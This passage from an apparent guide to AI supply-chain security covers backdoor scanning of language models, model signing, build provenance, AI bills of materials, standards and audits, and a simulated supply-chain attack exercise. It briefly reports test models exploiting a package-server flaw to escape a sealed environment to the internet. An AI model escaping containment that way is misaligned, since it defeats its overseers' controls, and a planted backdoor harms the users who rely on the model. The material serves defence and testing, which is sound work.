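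*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses the structure of the task instead. If the correct answers follow a linear function *f*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) for any *r*. To evaluate a suspicious input *x*, the defender picks a random *r*, runs the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and subtracts the second output from the first. With suitable arithmetic, each query on its own looks completely random, so the attacker's chosen input never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even for an input that contains the trigger.

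These defences are compatible with the undetectability theorems because they work without establishing whether the model has a backdoor. But they need assumptions about the correct answers. No known formula would let the company recover the answer to a customer's question about a burst pipe from replies to random questions, and adding noise to a sentence can change its meaning. For the insurance assistant, it is more practical to limit what a backdoor could do, for example by blocking web addresses the company hasn't approved.

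### A weight test for the insurance company

The seeded-data test has already produced most of what the engineer needs to try out a scanner. She has three models trained on all the marked conversations and three trained on none, and she should run the scanner on all six before deleting them.

1. Confirm with the known triggers that the marked models learned the behaviours, then see which triggers the scanner recovers. The replies in German, Spanish and French differ from question to question, so a measure that looks for one fixed reply may miss them. A language detector is a better measure here.
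2. Scan the downloaded model and the final compressed one. If the scanner can't read the compressed format, convert that file back to full precision. The weights keep their rounded values, so a behaviour that compression released should still be there.
3. Send both versions the same ordinary questions, and repeat them with different dates, languages and conversation lengths.
4. Try any suspicious phrase on a clean model of the same family. If it causes the same trouble there, it is more likely to be a jailbreak than a planted backdoor.
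5. Record the scanner's version, the file's hash, and how many of the known backdoors the scanner found.

The last number determines how much a clean scan should reassure the engineer. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12%. If it catches only 20% of the kinds an attacker would choose, a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 0.8%.

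## Verifying where models and data came from

However good the scan is, the engineer still depends partly on whoever trained the model, so she needs to know who that was and whether her files are the ones they released. Hashes, signatures and build records can establish both, provided the pipeline checks them and stops when a check fails.

### What a model signature covers

Hashes work for models the same way they do in the gateway's lock file. With SHA-256, the most common kind, changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. But a hash published next to a model gives little protection alone, because an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A signature solves this, since the attacker would also need the producer's secret key.

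A model usually consists of several files, so signing only one would leave the others open to tampering. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s common format for signing them together. The signing program hashes every file, including the configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

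Suppose an attacker changes one byte of the weights after the release.

1. The engineer's verification program hashes the files again. The hash of the weights no longer matches the manifest, so the check fails.
2. If the attacker also corrects the hash in the manifest, the producer's signature no longer matches the manifest, and the check still fails.
3. If the attacker signs the corrected manifest with a different key, the hashes and the signature are both valid. The check fails only if the engineer has specified whose signature she expects.

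The third case is the easiest to get wrong. With Sigstore, a service that OMS supports, a producer can sign through an existing online account instead of managing a long-term key. To verify the signature, the engineer must specify the signer's identity and the service that confirms it. The engineer should take both from the developer's own website, because a script that copied them from the signature file would accept a signature from anyone.

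OMS also accepts ordinary keys and certificates, including self-signed ones, although Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations' security policies discourage self-signed certificates.

There is little evidence of how many producers sign their models. HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS, names NVIDIA's NGC catalog as an adopter, but one large catalog is not evidence of how common signing is elsewhere. The engineer may well find that her chosen model is unsigned. She then has to rely on the hashes she recorded at intake, which protect only against later changes.

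### From the producer to the running assistant

The producer's signature is no longer valid once a company fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The company then has to sign its own files, and each stage has to check the signature from the stage before.

| Handover | What the signature covers | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub to company | All the files in the release | The producer | The intake routine |
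| Fine-tuning to compression | New weights, settings, tokenizer and reviewed template | The fine-tuning job | The compression job |
| Compression to packaging | The compressed model and the same supporting files | The compression job | The packaging job |
| Packaging to server | The container image | The packaging job | The server, before it starts the image |

Each job needs its own signing identity. If all jobs shared one key, an intruder in the packaging job could replace the model and sign the replacement as if it had come from fine-tuning. With separate identities, the checks cover the swap between fine-tuning and packaging, which the company's earlier tests would have missed.

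The engineer should verify the complete download on the isolated machine, without opening any files, before removing those she doesn't need. The intake routine keeps only some of the producer's files and discards any scripts, but the manifest lists them all. If she removed files first, a genuine release could fail verification.

The company can hash and sign its training data in the same way. It should do this for the exact copy it trained on, because a public dataset may change later. Filtering produces a new file with a new hash, so the record has to link the original dataset, the filter's version and the filtered copy.

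### Build records and SLSA levels

A signature identifies who released a file. A build attestation, or provenance record, describes how they made it, and usually includes the output's hash, the service that ran the job, and the version of the source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades how well such records are protected. Its current version, 1.2, has one track for builds and another for source code. The build levels could apply to the company's fine-tuning as follows.

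| Build level | Main requirement | Fine-tuning example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The engineer trains the model on her own machine and copies it to the pipeline |
| 1 | A record of how the item was made | Her script lists the code, base model and dataset, but anyone with access to the machine could edit the list |
| 2 | A hosted service runs the job and signs the record | Later changes to the record become detectable |
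| 3 | The service isolates jobs and keeps the signing key away from their code | A malicious package in the training job can't forge the record |

*SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, generates these records for models on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud. Its developers suggest that the software serving a model could check the record before accepting a new version.

A record with a high level may not cover training. Suppose the company fine-tunes a model on a rented machine, and its build service then downloads the finished weights and packs them into the image. The service could meet level 3 and accurately record the packing, but the record would contain nothing about the dataset. Testers therefore need to check which inputs the record lists as well as its level.

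An attacker could also delete a model's provenance record or bill of materials. If the model's OMS signature doesn't cover the hashes of those documents, it would remain valid. A developer writing on GitHub as ralphbean asks whether the signature should cover them. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, says OpenSSF aims to support signed provenance in later releases. Until then, the company has to require each document separately in its own rules.

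### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what a model or system contains, so that a company can quickly check whether it uses a component with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX can list a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and a training dataset as one of type "data", according to *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that scores these bills. Older versions may not be enough, since guidance from Germany's cybersecurity agency (BSI, 2025) calls for at least CycloneDX 1.6 or SPDX 3.0.1.

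The most specific government guidance on AI comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which published a voluntary list of minimum elements for a bill of materials in May. Its seven groups of elements cover the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The most useful elements for verification are the hashes of the models and datasets, the origin of the data, any earlier model that a model was derived from, and the signature of the bill's author.

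The organisation that writes a model's bill of materials may not be the one that produced the model. An outsider can compile a bill from the model's web page and sign it, and the signature will be valid even if the page is wrong. The G7 group lists the bill's author and the model's producer in separate fields, and asks authors to mark the model's hash as unknown if they don't have the file. It also warns that a bill is not sufficient by itself and that companies have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

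General software guidance has moved the same way. In July 2026, the US agency CISA and partners in other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which adds component hashes and the author's signature to the 2021 list.

The information available about most models falls well short of these lists. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran OWASP's bill-of-materials generator on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator fills in a bill from the model's public page and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

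| Information | Share of bills that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |

The average score makes the bills look more informative than they are. Every bill received the full 20 points for "required fields", before any deductions, but these fields hold details such as the bill's own format and serial number. Nearly all the bills also had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

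Some of the gaps probably come from the generator rather than the publishers. None of the 97,940 bills included an intended use, although this is a standard part of a model card (the publisher's description of a model). Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may have affected the results. Their figures are best read as what a company would get today by running this tool on a public model, and they may understate what a careful reader could find on the model's page.

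Completeness is also easier to measure than accuracy. For ordinary software, researchers can compare a bill of materials with the finished program. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes JBomAudit, a tool that does this for Java. A model's weights contain no list of datasets, so a publisher could leave a dataset out of the bill and nobody could tell from the weights. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* argues that many such details can be captured reliably only while the model is being trained or built.

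Adoption of software bills of materials is limited even for ordinary software. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with them.

### Proving how a model was trained

An outsider can check the record of a software build by repeating the build, if the developers have removed sources of variation such as timestamps. Training a model is much harder to repeat exactly.

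Part of the difficulty is that a training program shuffles the examples and may start from random numbers, but recording the random seed solves that. Rounding is harder to control. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip, the software version and the timing of the run. Each training step builds on the last, so a tiny difference can grow. Some settings fix the order, but they can slow training and generally require the same hardware and software.

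A different hash after a second training run is therefore poor evidence of tampering. The engineer could repeat her fine-tuning for about $9, at the prices assumed for the seeded-data test, and compare the two models' answers rather than their hashes. This would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. She can't repeat the base model's training because she doesn't have the data.

Another approach is to rerun only part of the training. The trainer saves the model at regular intervals, and a checker repeats some of the intervals from their saved starting points and tests whether each result is close enough to the next saved model. This takes less computation than repeating all of the training, but it can miss tampering in the intervals that aren't repeated. If the trainer used undeclared data in one of 100 intervals, a checker who repeated ten at random would have only a 10% chance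 of picking the right one. The checker also needs access to the training data and has to allow for rounding differences, so a small malicious change might go unnoticed.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to share the data, because they prove cryptographically that a stated computation produced a stated result without revealing the inputs. But producing one takes far more computing than the original calculation, which makes them impractical for training large language models.

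Monitoring the training run as it happens takes fewer resources. AIBoMGen, a proof-of-concept platform by Vandendriessche and colleagues, does this by running the training itself. The user submits a dataset, a starting model and settings. The platform then trains the model in a container, records the environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs both a training record and a bill of materials. In the team's own evaluation, it reliably detected unauthorised changes to all these items and added negligible running time.

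The main drawback is limited flexibility. Users can't run their own code, because it could falsify the record, and the prototype supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, so the insurance company couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model. Everyone who relies on the record also has to trust the platform, which has its own supply chain. For example, AIBoMGen checks its containers with Trivy, the scanner that attackers poisoned in March 2026.

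Special hardware can reduce that dependence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's administrator should not be able to alter. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two systems that use one. Atlas records training steps in a permanent log, and Laminator certifies properties of a model and its training. A third system, AICert, uses a security chip to link the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights, and can already handle fine-tuning inside a fixed container. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents a similar proof of concept for a hardware-backed bill of materials. The drawbacks are extra cost, dependence on particular hardware, and the flaws researchers have repeatedly found in these protected areas.

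Even a perfect proof would show only that certain data and code produced certain weights, not that the data was free of poison. With such a proof, the company could rule out that the weights were swapped later, and would know exactly which data to examine.

### Malicious releases with valid records

An attack on 11 May 2026 made the case against relying on provenance much stronger. Attackers used the release pipeline of TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools, to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the main JavaScript package registry. All had valid SLSA provenance. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls it the first documented case of its kind on npm.

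Three weeks later, an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 malicious packages. BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker put a fake release job on temporary branches. The main branch's protection didn't cover these separate copies of the code. The job obtained short-lived publishing tokens, and npm accepted the packages. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that the packages' provenance was accurate because Red Hat's pipeline had built them. Attackers had also misused the publishing paths of Ultralytics and LiteLLM.

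A model could have the same problem. If someone took over the producer's training service, the service would sign backdoored models just as it signs good ones.

Build records are still useful despite these cases. Attackers who steal only a publishing token can upload files without going through the pipeline, but those files will lack a valid build record. AutoDoc Security Notes, a personal blog, argues that the malicious releases of Axios, another JavaScript package, could be caught this way because they lacked the provenance that genuine releases had. The March versions of LiteLLM also bypassed the project's pipeline. Strictly requiring a valid record forces an attacker to take over the build process, which is usually harder and leaves more evidence.

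Checking the contents of the build record can also stop some attacks from inside the pipeline. GitHub's build records normally include the branch and the file that defines the job, so a rule that accepted only releases from the main branch would probably have blocked the Red Hat packages. In LiteLLM's October attack, the record contained the name of the lookalike repository. Such a rule would not have helped with TanStack if AutoDoc Security Notes is right that SLSA checkers couldn't distinguish the malicious releases from genuine ones.

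The records also help after an attack. If the insurance company learns that a version of its training software was malicious, it can look up which models that version produced and retrain only those. *SLSA for Models* lists this as one benefit of provenance. Without records, the company might have to retrain every model or guess from file dates. None of these accounts compares investigations with and without records, so it is unclear how much time the records save.

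### Tests that show whether verification is enforced

A company can have a signature on every file and still accept a file that someone has replaced. Its pipeline may run the verification command but ignore an error, or check a file and then download it again without checking the new copy. An engineer can test for these problems by submitting harmless files that each have one fault.

| Test | How to prepare the sample | Correct result | A likely reason for the wrong result |
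|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Use a correctly signed model with all its records | Accept | The rules are too strict, or the check is broken |
| Altered file | Change one byte of the weights and keep the original signature | Reject | The pipeline ignores the error |
| Wrong signer | Sign an unchanged model correctly from a different account | Reject | The pipeline accepts any valid signature |
| Missing record | Remove the signature, then repeat with only the build record missing | Reject | The pipeline checks records only if it finds them |
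| Old version | Submit a withdrawn release with its genuine signature and records | Reject | The pipeline has no list of withdrawn versions |
| Wrong branch | Run the real build job from a temporary branch | Reject | The pipeline doesn't check what the build record contains |

The engineer first tests the sample without a fault, because a pipeline that rejects everything would pass the other tests. The engineer should also read the reason for each rejection. If the pipeline rejected the altered model because its folder had an unfamiliar name, the test doesn't show whether the pipeline checks signatures.

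The old version needs a different defence from the others, since its hashes, signatures and records are all still correct. An attacker might reintroduce it because it has a known flaw. The company has to keep its own list of approved or withdrawn hashes where the model hub and the build jobs can't change it. "Old" should mean withdrawn, because a company that pins versions often has good reasons to use one that isn't the newest. Staff may also need to restore an earlier version in an emergency, so the test should include the emergency procedure.

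She should run the relevant tests at every handover, on a test copy of the system. At the last handover, she points the server's image tag at an older, correctly signed image and restarts the server. If the older version starts, anyone who can move that tag can choose which version customers use.

In a final trial, the engineer simulates an outage by blocking the connection to the signing service or crashing the verification program, then submits an unsigned model. The pipeline should stop and alert someone. However, an engineer working against a deadline may have added a setting that skips the check when the service is down, which would let an attacker who can cause an outage get an unsigned model through.

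## What audits, standards and laws require

A company knows which tests it ran, but customers and regulators usually see only a statement that it followed a standard or passed an audit. The value of that statement depends on what the standard requires. Most official wording on AI supply chains calls for a policy, a record or a scan rather than an attack simulation.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

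Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets cybersecurity duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems used to screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter how they work. "Where appropriate", the technical solutions must include "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning).

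Article 15 of the EU AI Act mainly requires protective measures. Its requirement for measures to "detect" poisoning comes closest to requiring a scan, but the article sets no detection rate and does not mention simulated attacks. It is stricter about accuracy. The instructions for use must declare a system's accuracy levels and metrics, but they don't have to declare how much poisoned data a filter catches. The article also doesn't name software packages or build pipelines, so these fall under the general duty to resist attackers who exploit "system vulnerabilities".

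The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. The insurance company's assistant is probably not high-risk, since it only answers questions about claims, but a system that set prices for life or health insurance would be.

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice is for companies that develop models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, its chairs call it "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. The Act's obligations for these companies have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The code doesn't cover the insurance company,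 but the company can check whether the publisher of its model has signed it.

The chapter's security commitments are mostly about protecting the model from intruders. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, quotes the requirement for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" and says this is meant to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. A summary by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists protection against exploitable vulnerabilities, unauthorised network access and insider threats, and protection of unreleased model parameters.

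These measures also make tampering harder, because insiders without access to the weights can't change them. But a developer that keeps every intruder out could still train on a poisoned web page. ALLAI mentions filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure, but a filter that removes dangerous knowledge would not necessarily remove a backdoor.

### NIST's guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy of attacks, a guide to secure development and a draft set of security controls.

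The taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2025) gives attacks standard names and numbers but sets no requirements. Its section on supply-chain attacks, NISTAML.05, describes data poisoning and model poisoning. The section mentions that AI also inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software, but it covers only attacks that exploit the statistical side of machine learning. An auditor could therefore test for every attack it describes without checking for a malicious package like the LiteLLM releases.

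The development guide, NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024), is the most specific of the three. It lists tasks, gives each a priority and adds recommendations for AI. The most relevant tasks are these.

| Task | Operative words | Priority | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PW.3.1 | "Analyze data for signs of data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering" | High | Scan |
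| PW.3.2 | "document which data do not have known provenance" | Medium | Record |
| PW.4.4 | "Scan and thoroughly test acquired AI models and their components" | High | Scan, plus tests of an unspecified kind |
| PW.7.2 | "Scan all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and other security issues" | High | Scan |
| PS.2.1 | "Generate and provide cryptographic hashes or digital signatures" | Medium | Record that others can verify |
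| PW.8.1 | "Several forms of code testing can be used for AI models" | High | Simulation is optional |

The last task lists penetration testing and red-teaming among the possible forms. A company could satisfy the recommendation by red-teaming the finished model with prompts, without simulating an attack on its supply chain.

NIST says the profile is "not a checklist to follow" and expects organisations to adapt it or leave items out. A company that says it follows SP 800-218A therefore reveals little unless it also lists the tasks it chose. The profile also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it doesn't cover the insurance company's server fetching a container image.

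The profile supplements version 1.1 of NIST's general framework for secure software. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) have published a draft of the next version, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*.

The backdoor recommendation is the hardest to interpret. NIST gave it high priority in July 2024, but wrote in its taxonomy eight months later that "new approaches are required to detect vulnerabilities in models" such as those left by poisoning. The profile sets no minimum detection rate, so a company could meet the recommendation with a scanner that misses most backdoors. The taxonomy also suggests treating models as "untrusted system components" and designing the application to limit the harm their outputs can do, which is easier to follow.

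NIST is still developing its AI "overlays", each of which adapts SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to one type of AI system. The only overlay with draft controls so far is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) released in January, which does not cover text-generating assistants. It includes 11 example controls. One of them, RA-05, calls for vulnerability scanning "at system deployment, after significant AI model or pipeline changes" and at intervals the organisation chooses. The outline lists penetration testing, provenance and component authenticity only as possible additions.

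NIST planned to issue the first two volumes for public comment by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. On 20 October 2026, the project page, now called NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still showed the January outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The overlays don't yet include guidance for chatbots, so a vendor can't validly claim that its chatbot complies with them.

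### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but it marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Under its definitions, the insurance company is both a Developer, because it adapts a model, and a System Operator, because it deploys one.

Most of the supply-chain requirements call for policies and records. Developers and operators "shall follow secure software supply chain processes". An operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. A developer "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that it makes available to others.

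The code also says developers and operators "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using", and it requires operators to test a system before deployment. But it doesn't say that either test must include tampering, so the company could meet both requirements by repeating the publisher's benchmarks and running a set of jailbreak prompts. The code only recommends using independent security testers.

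According to the code, the discovery of poisoned public data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)". It therefore requires developers to document where the data came from and how they obtained it, and recommends recording each page's address and the date and time of collection. These records would help developers investigate an attack, though not prevent it. If Wikipedia editors found that a malicious edit had been live for ten minutes on a certain day, a developer could check whether its copy of the page dated from those ten minutes. US guidance in *AI Data Security* (2025) similarly lists the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as risks at the collection stage.

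The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. It builds on the UK code, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Much of the wording is the same, but the provisions are numbered differently. For example, the duty to assess the risks of external components is provision 2.4 in the UK code and 5.1.2-4 in the standard.

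TS 104 216, the companion specification for assessing conformance with EN 304 223, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. Without agreed assessment methods, two auditors could check the same provision with very different amounts of testing. EN 304 223 is also separate from the AI Act. The Estonian standards body's entry for the standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no linked directive or regulation, so a certificate based on it would not by itself prove compliance with Article 15 of the Act.

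### Annual audits and system cards

Illinois SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is very unlikely to coincide with an attack as brief as the one on LiteLLM in March 2026. It can still be useful if it tests the checks that run the rest of the year, for instance by sending a harmless marker package through the company's normal update process.

Public evidence about frontier models often comes from a system card, in which the developer describes a model's tests and risks, or from an outside evaluator's report. To assess the supply chain, readers need to know how the developer checked its training data for tampering and tested its dependencies, and whether the deployed weights have the same hash as the weights the evaluators tested. A low jailbreak rate in either document is not evidence about any of these.

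If a report doesn't mention one of these, "not disclosed" is a more accurate description than "not tested". The developer may have run tests without publishing them, and it has good reason to keep details of its build systems from attackers. But the omission also isn't evidence that anyone tested the supply chain.

A business customer can ask for more than the public documents contain. NIST's profile suggests a contract that assigns each security practice to one party and specifies "how each party will attest to its conformance". The profile also recommends that organisations document the parts of a model that their secure-development practices don't cover. A developer that follows this advice should have a list of those parts, which may be more informative than the system card.

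### How to judge an audit claim

Six questions will usually show what a claim to have tested "the supply chain" means.

1. Which stages did the auditor test? Compare the answer with the company's coverage matrix, and treat any stage the auditor doesn't mention as untested.
2. Which exact versions? Ask for the hash of each model, dataset and container image, and compare it with what is in use today. For packages, ask for the lock file.
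3. What did the auditor simulate? Find out where each harmless attack entered the pipeline and which defence should have stopped it.
4. How many trials did the auditor run, and how much did they differ?
5. What did the tests miss? Ask for the failures and for each scanner's results on known bad and known clean items.
6. Who chose the attacks, ran them and scored the results? An independent firm may have relied on the company's staff for all three, and staff who know the date of an exercise may be unusually alert.

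On the fourth question, if the defences stop all *n* simulated attacks, the highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is about 45% for five attacks, 22% for twelve and 5% for 59. The formula assumes that the attacks are independent and a random sample of those the company might face. Resubmitting the same file to a program that always gives the same answer adds no information.

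### An invented audit statement

Suppose an outside firm gives the insurance company this statement, and the company wants to show it to a large customer.

> "In March we tested the supply chain of the claims assistant. We scanned every model file and software dependency and found nothing malicious. We simulated twelve supply-chain attacks, and the company's defences blocked all of them. The assistant meets NIST SP 800-218A and OWASP LLM04."

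The customer asks the six questions, and the firm sends its records.

| Question | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Stages | Model intake and the gateway's packages, but not the dataset, build pipeline or container registry |
| Versions | The firm scanned the model as downloaded, but the assistant runs a fine-tuned, compressed version with a different hash |
| Simulation | The firm wrote twelve pickle files that would each start a harmless program, for submission through the intake form |
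| Trials | Twelve, all of the same kind |
| Misses | None recorded, but the firm submitted no clean model and didn't try its scanners on known bad items |
| Who checked | The firm wrote the files, and the company's engineer submitted them and recorded the results |

Every sentence about the tests is roughly true, but the statement as a whole is misleading. The intake routine stops any model that needs a pickle, so the twelve rejections show only that this one rule works. The 22% figure doesn't apply because twelve similar pickles are not a random sample of supply-chain attacks. The tests provide no evidence about a doctored template or a malicious package update. The firm also didn't test a clean model, so it can't rule out that the intake form was broken and rejected everything.

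The package scan relied on published advisories, so it couldn't detect new malware. The scan of the downloaded model provides no evidence about changes made during or after fine-tuning.

The references to standards add almost nothing. The firm doesn't say which tasks from the NIST profile it checked. It also cites "LLM04" without a year. If it means the 2025 entry, on poisoning, the claim is unsupported, because the firm never examined the training data. If it means the 2026 entry, on the supply chain, the firm tested only part of the category.

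An accurate statement would be less impressive but more useful.

> "We wrote twelve harmless pickle files, and in March the company's engineer submitted them to the model-intake routine, which rejected all of them. We did not submit a clean model. We scanned the model as downloaded, but not the version customers use. We compared the gateway's packages with published advisories. We did not test the training data, the build pipeline or the container registry."

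With this version, the customer can decide whether the untested stages matter for its purposes. The company can also see an easy next step, which is to submit a clean model through the same form and scan the file that the assistant actually runs.

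## Building an automated test of the whole supply chain

According to the corrected audit statement, three stages of the insurance company's supply chain remain untested: the training data, the build pipeline and the container registry. The engineer knows how to test each one separately, but she can't yet buy a tool that sends tampered items into every stage, follows each item to the running assistant, cleans up and repeats the test. Most of the parts exist. The hard problems are keeping the tool isolated and working out what its results prove.

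### The test environment

The tool needs an isolated copy of everything between the outside sources and the customer. The engineer builds the copy from the same configuration files as the real pipeline, so that the tool tests the settings actually in use. She replaces each real password and key with a unique fake, so that if one leaks she can tell where it came from.

| Stage | What the copy contains | Example of a harmless marked attack | Success check |
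|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | A mirror with the approved packages and some newer versions | An update with a line that sends a message | The message arrives when the gateway starts |
| Training data | The submission form, the filters and a small fine-tuning run | Conversations that link a made-up branch office to a language | The trained model changes language |
| Build jobs | The same automated jobs, with fake keys | A scanning step that tries to read the publishing key | The fake key leaves the job |
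| Model registry, the company's store of approved models | Approved and withdrawn models | A chat template that adds a marker sentence | The sentence appears in the assistant's replies |
| Deployment | A server running the assistant | An older, correctly signed image under the current tag | The server starts the older image |

A separate machine, the collector, receives the messages and logs every outgoing connection. It also answers requests for outside addresses, because a job may bypass the mirror and try to download a package or model directly. Any request to the public PyPI or Hugging Face would count as a finding, even though no traffic reached the internet.

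Each attack has its own serial number and a clean twin, an ordinary item of the same type. After each trial, the tool restores every machine from a saved image, including the build caches. Otherwise a package left over from one trial could run in the next, and the tool would attribute its effects to the wrong attack. The tool then checks the restored disks against their original hashes. It occasionally runs a trial with no attack, which should produce no messages.

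The package mirror needs the strictest containment. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber test in a sealed environment whose only network path was a server that fetched and stored outside packages. *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the models under test exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, JFrog's Artifactory, and then reached the open internet. The insurance company's mirror should therefore have no live connection to any public index, and staff can copy packages in on a disk.

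Three more rules limit the damage if something still gets out:

- A marker looks for a secret file that exists only in the test environment, and exits if the file is missing or a set date has passed.
- No machine in the environment holds customer data or working credentials.
- Someone on duty can disconnect the environment physically, without using any software under test.

The test environment needs a one-way link that sends its alerts to the staff who handle real ones. Without it, the exercise could measure what the pipeline blocked but not what the staff noticed.

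### What to measure

An attack escapes if it triggers its success check, for example when the marker runs in the gateway or a fake key reaches the collector. The escape rate is the share of submitted attacks that escape.

The detection rate for a stage is the number of attacks that raised an alert there divided by the number that reached it. This excludes attacks that an earlier stage stopped, because counting them would make every later stage look worse than it is.

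Time to detection starts when the tampered item enters the copy and ends at the first alert that a person reads or that automatically stops the pipeline. In LiteLLM's October compromise, an alert the next morning would have come too late.

The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that the pipeline flags or stops.

Only attacks that go through the whole chain can show how many get past every stage. Testing each stage alone and multiplying the results assumes that the stages' misses are independent. If three checks each stop 70% of attacks, this method predicts that 0.3³, or 2.7%, will get past all three, but the figure is 30% if all three miss the same attacks.

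### An exercise at the insurance company

Suppose the engineer prepares 40 clean items and 40 attacks, five for each of the eight threats in the company's matrix. Thirty of the attacks enter through intake, as packages, data or model files. Five start in the build jobs and five in the container registry.

| Stage | Attacks that reached it | Blocked there | Raised an alert there |
|---|---|---|---|
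| Intake | 30 | 20 (67%) | 12 (40%) |
| Fine-tuning and build | 15 (10 from intake, 5 new) | 6 (40%) | 3 (20%) |
| Deployment | 14 (9 from the build, 5 new) | 4 (29%) | 5 (36%) |

Ten attacks escape, a rate of 25%. Three are poisoned datasets, three are backdoored models and two are changes to the build jobs. One is a package update that skipped the waiting period because it was labeled a security fix. The last is an old container image with a valid signature.

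The alerts are as informative as the escapes. Seventeen of the 20 alerts were for attacks that the pipeline also blocked. The other 13 blocked attacks left only a line in a log, so staff wouldn't have known about the attempts. Staff noticed three of the ten escapes, after 40 minutes, five hours and 26 hours, and never noticed the other seven. Reporting an "average time to detection" of about 11 hours would be very misleading, because that average covers only the three escapes that staff noticed.

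The pipeline also stopped three of the 40 clean items, or 7.5%. If the company handles 50 updates a week, that would be about four false alarms, which one person can investigate.

The overall escape rate depends on the mix of attacks. Without the five backdoored models it would be 7 out of 35, or 20%, even though the defences would be no better. The engineer should therefore report each threat separately, although five trials per threat prove very little. For example, none of the five pickles escaped, but that result is consistent with a true escape rate as high as 45%.

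### Why a 5% claim needs 59 trials

The company fixes what it can and wants to tell its customer that fewer than 5% of attacks would escape.

Suppose the true escape rate is 5%. Each attack then has a 95% chance of failing, and *n* independent attacks all fail with probability 0.95^*n*. For 58 attacks that probability is 5.1%, and for 59 it is 4.8%. If a pipeline's escape rate is 5% or more, the chance of seeing no escapes in 59 attacks is therefore less than 1 in 20, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

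One escape raises the required number to 93 trials, and two raise it to 124. A claim of less than 1% needs 299 trials without an escape. The company has to choose the number of trials before it starts, because it could otherwise keep adding trials until the result looked good. If it repairs the pipeline after an escape, it has to start counting again, since the earlier trials tested a different pipeline.

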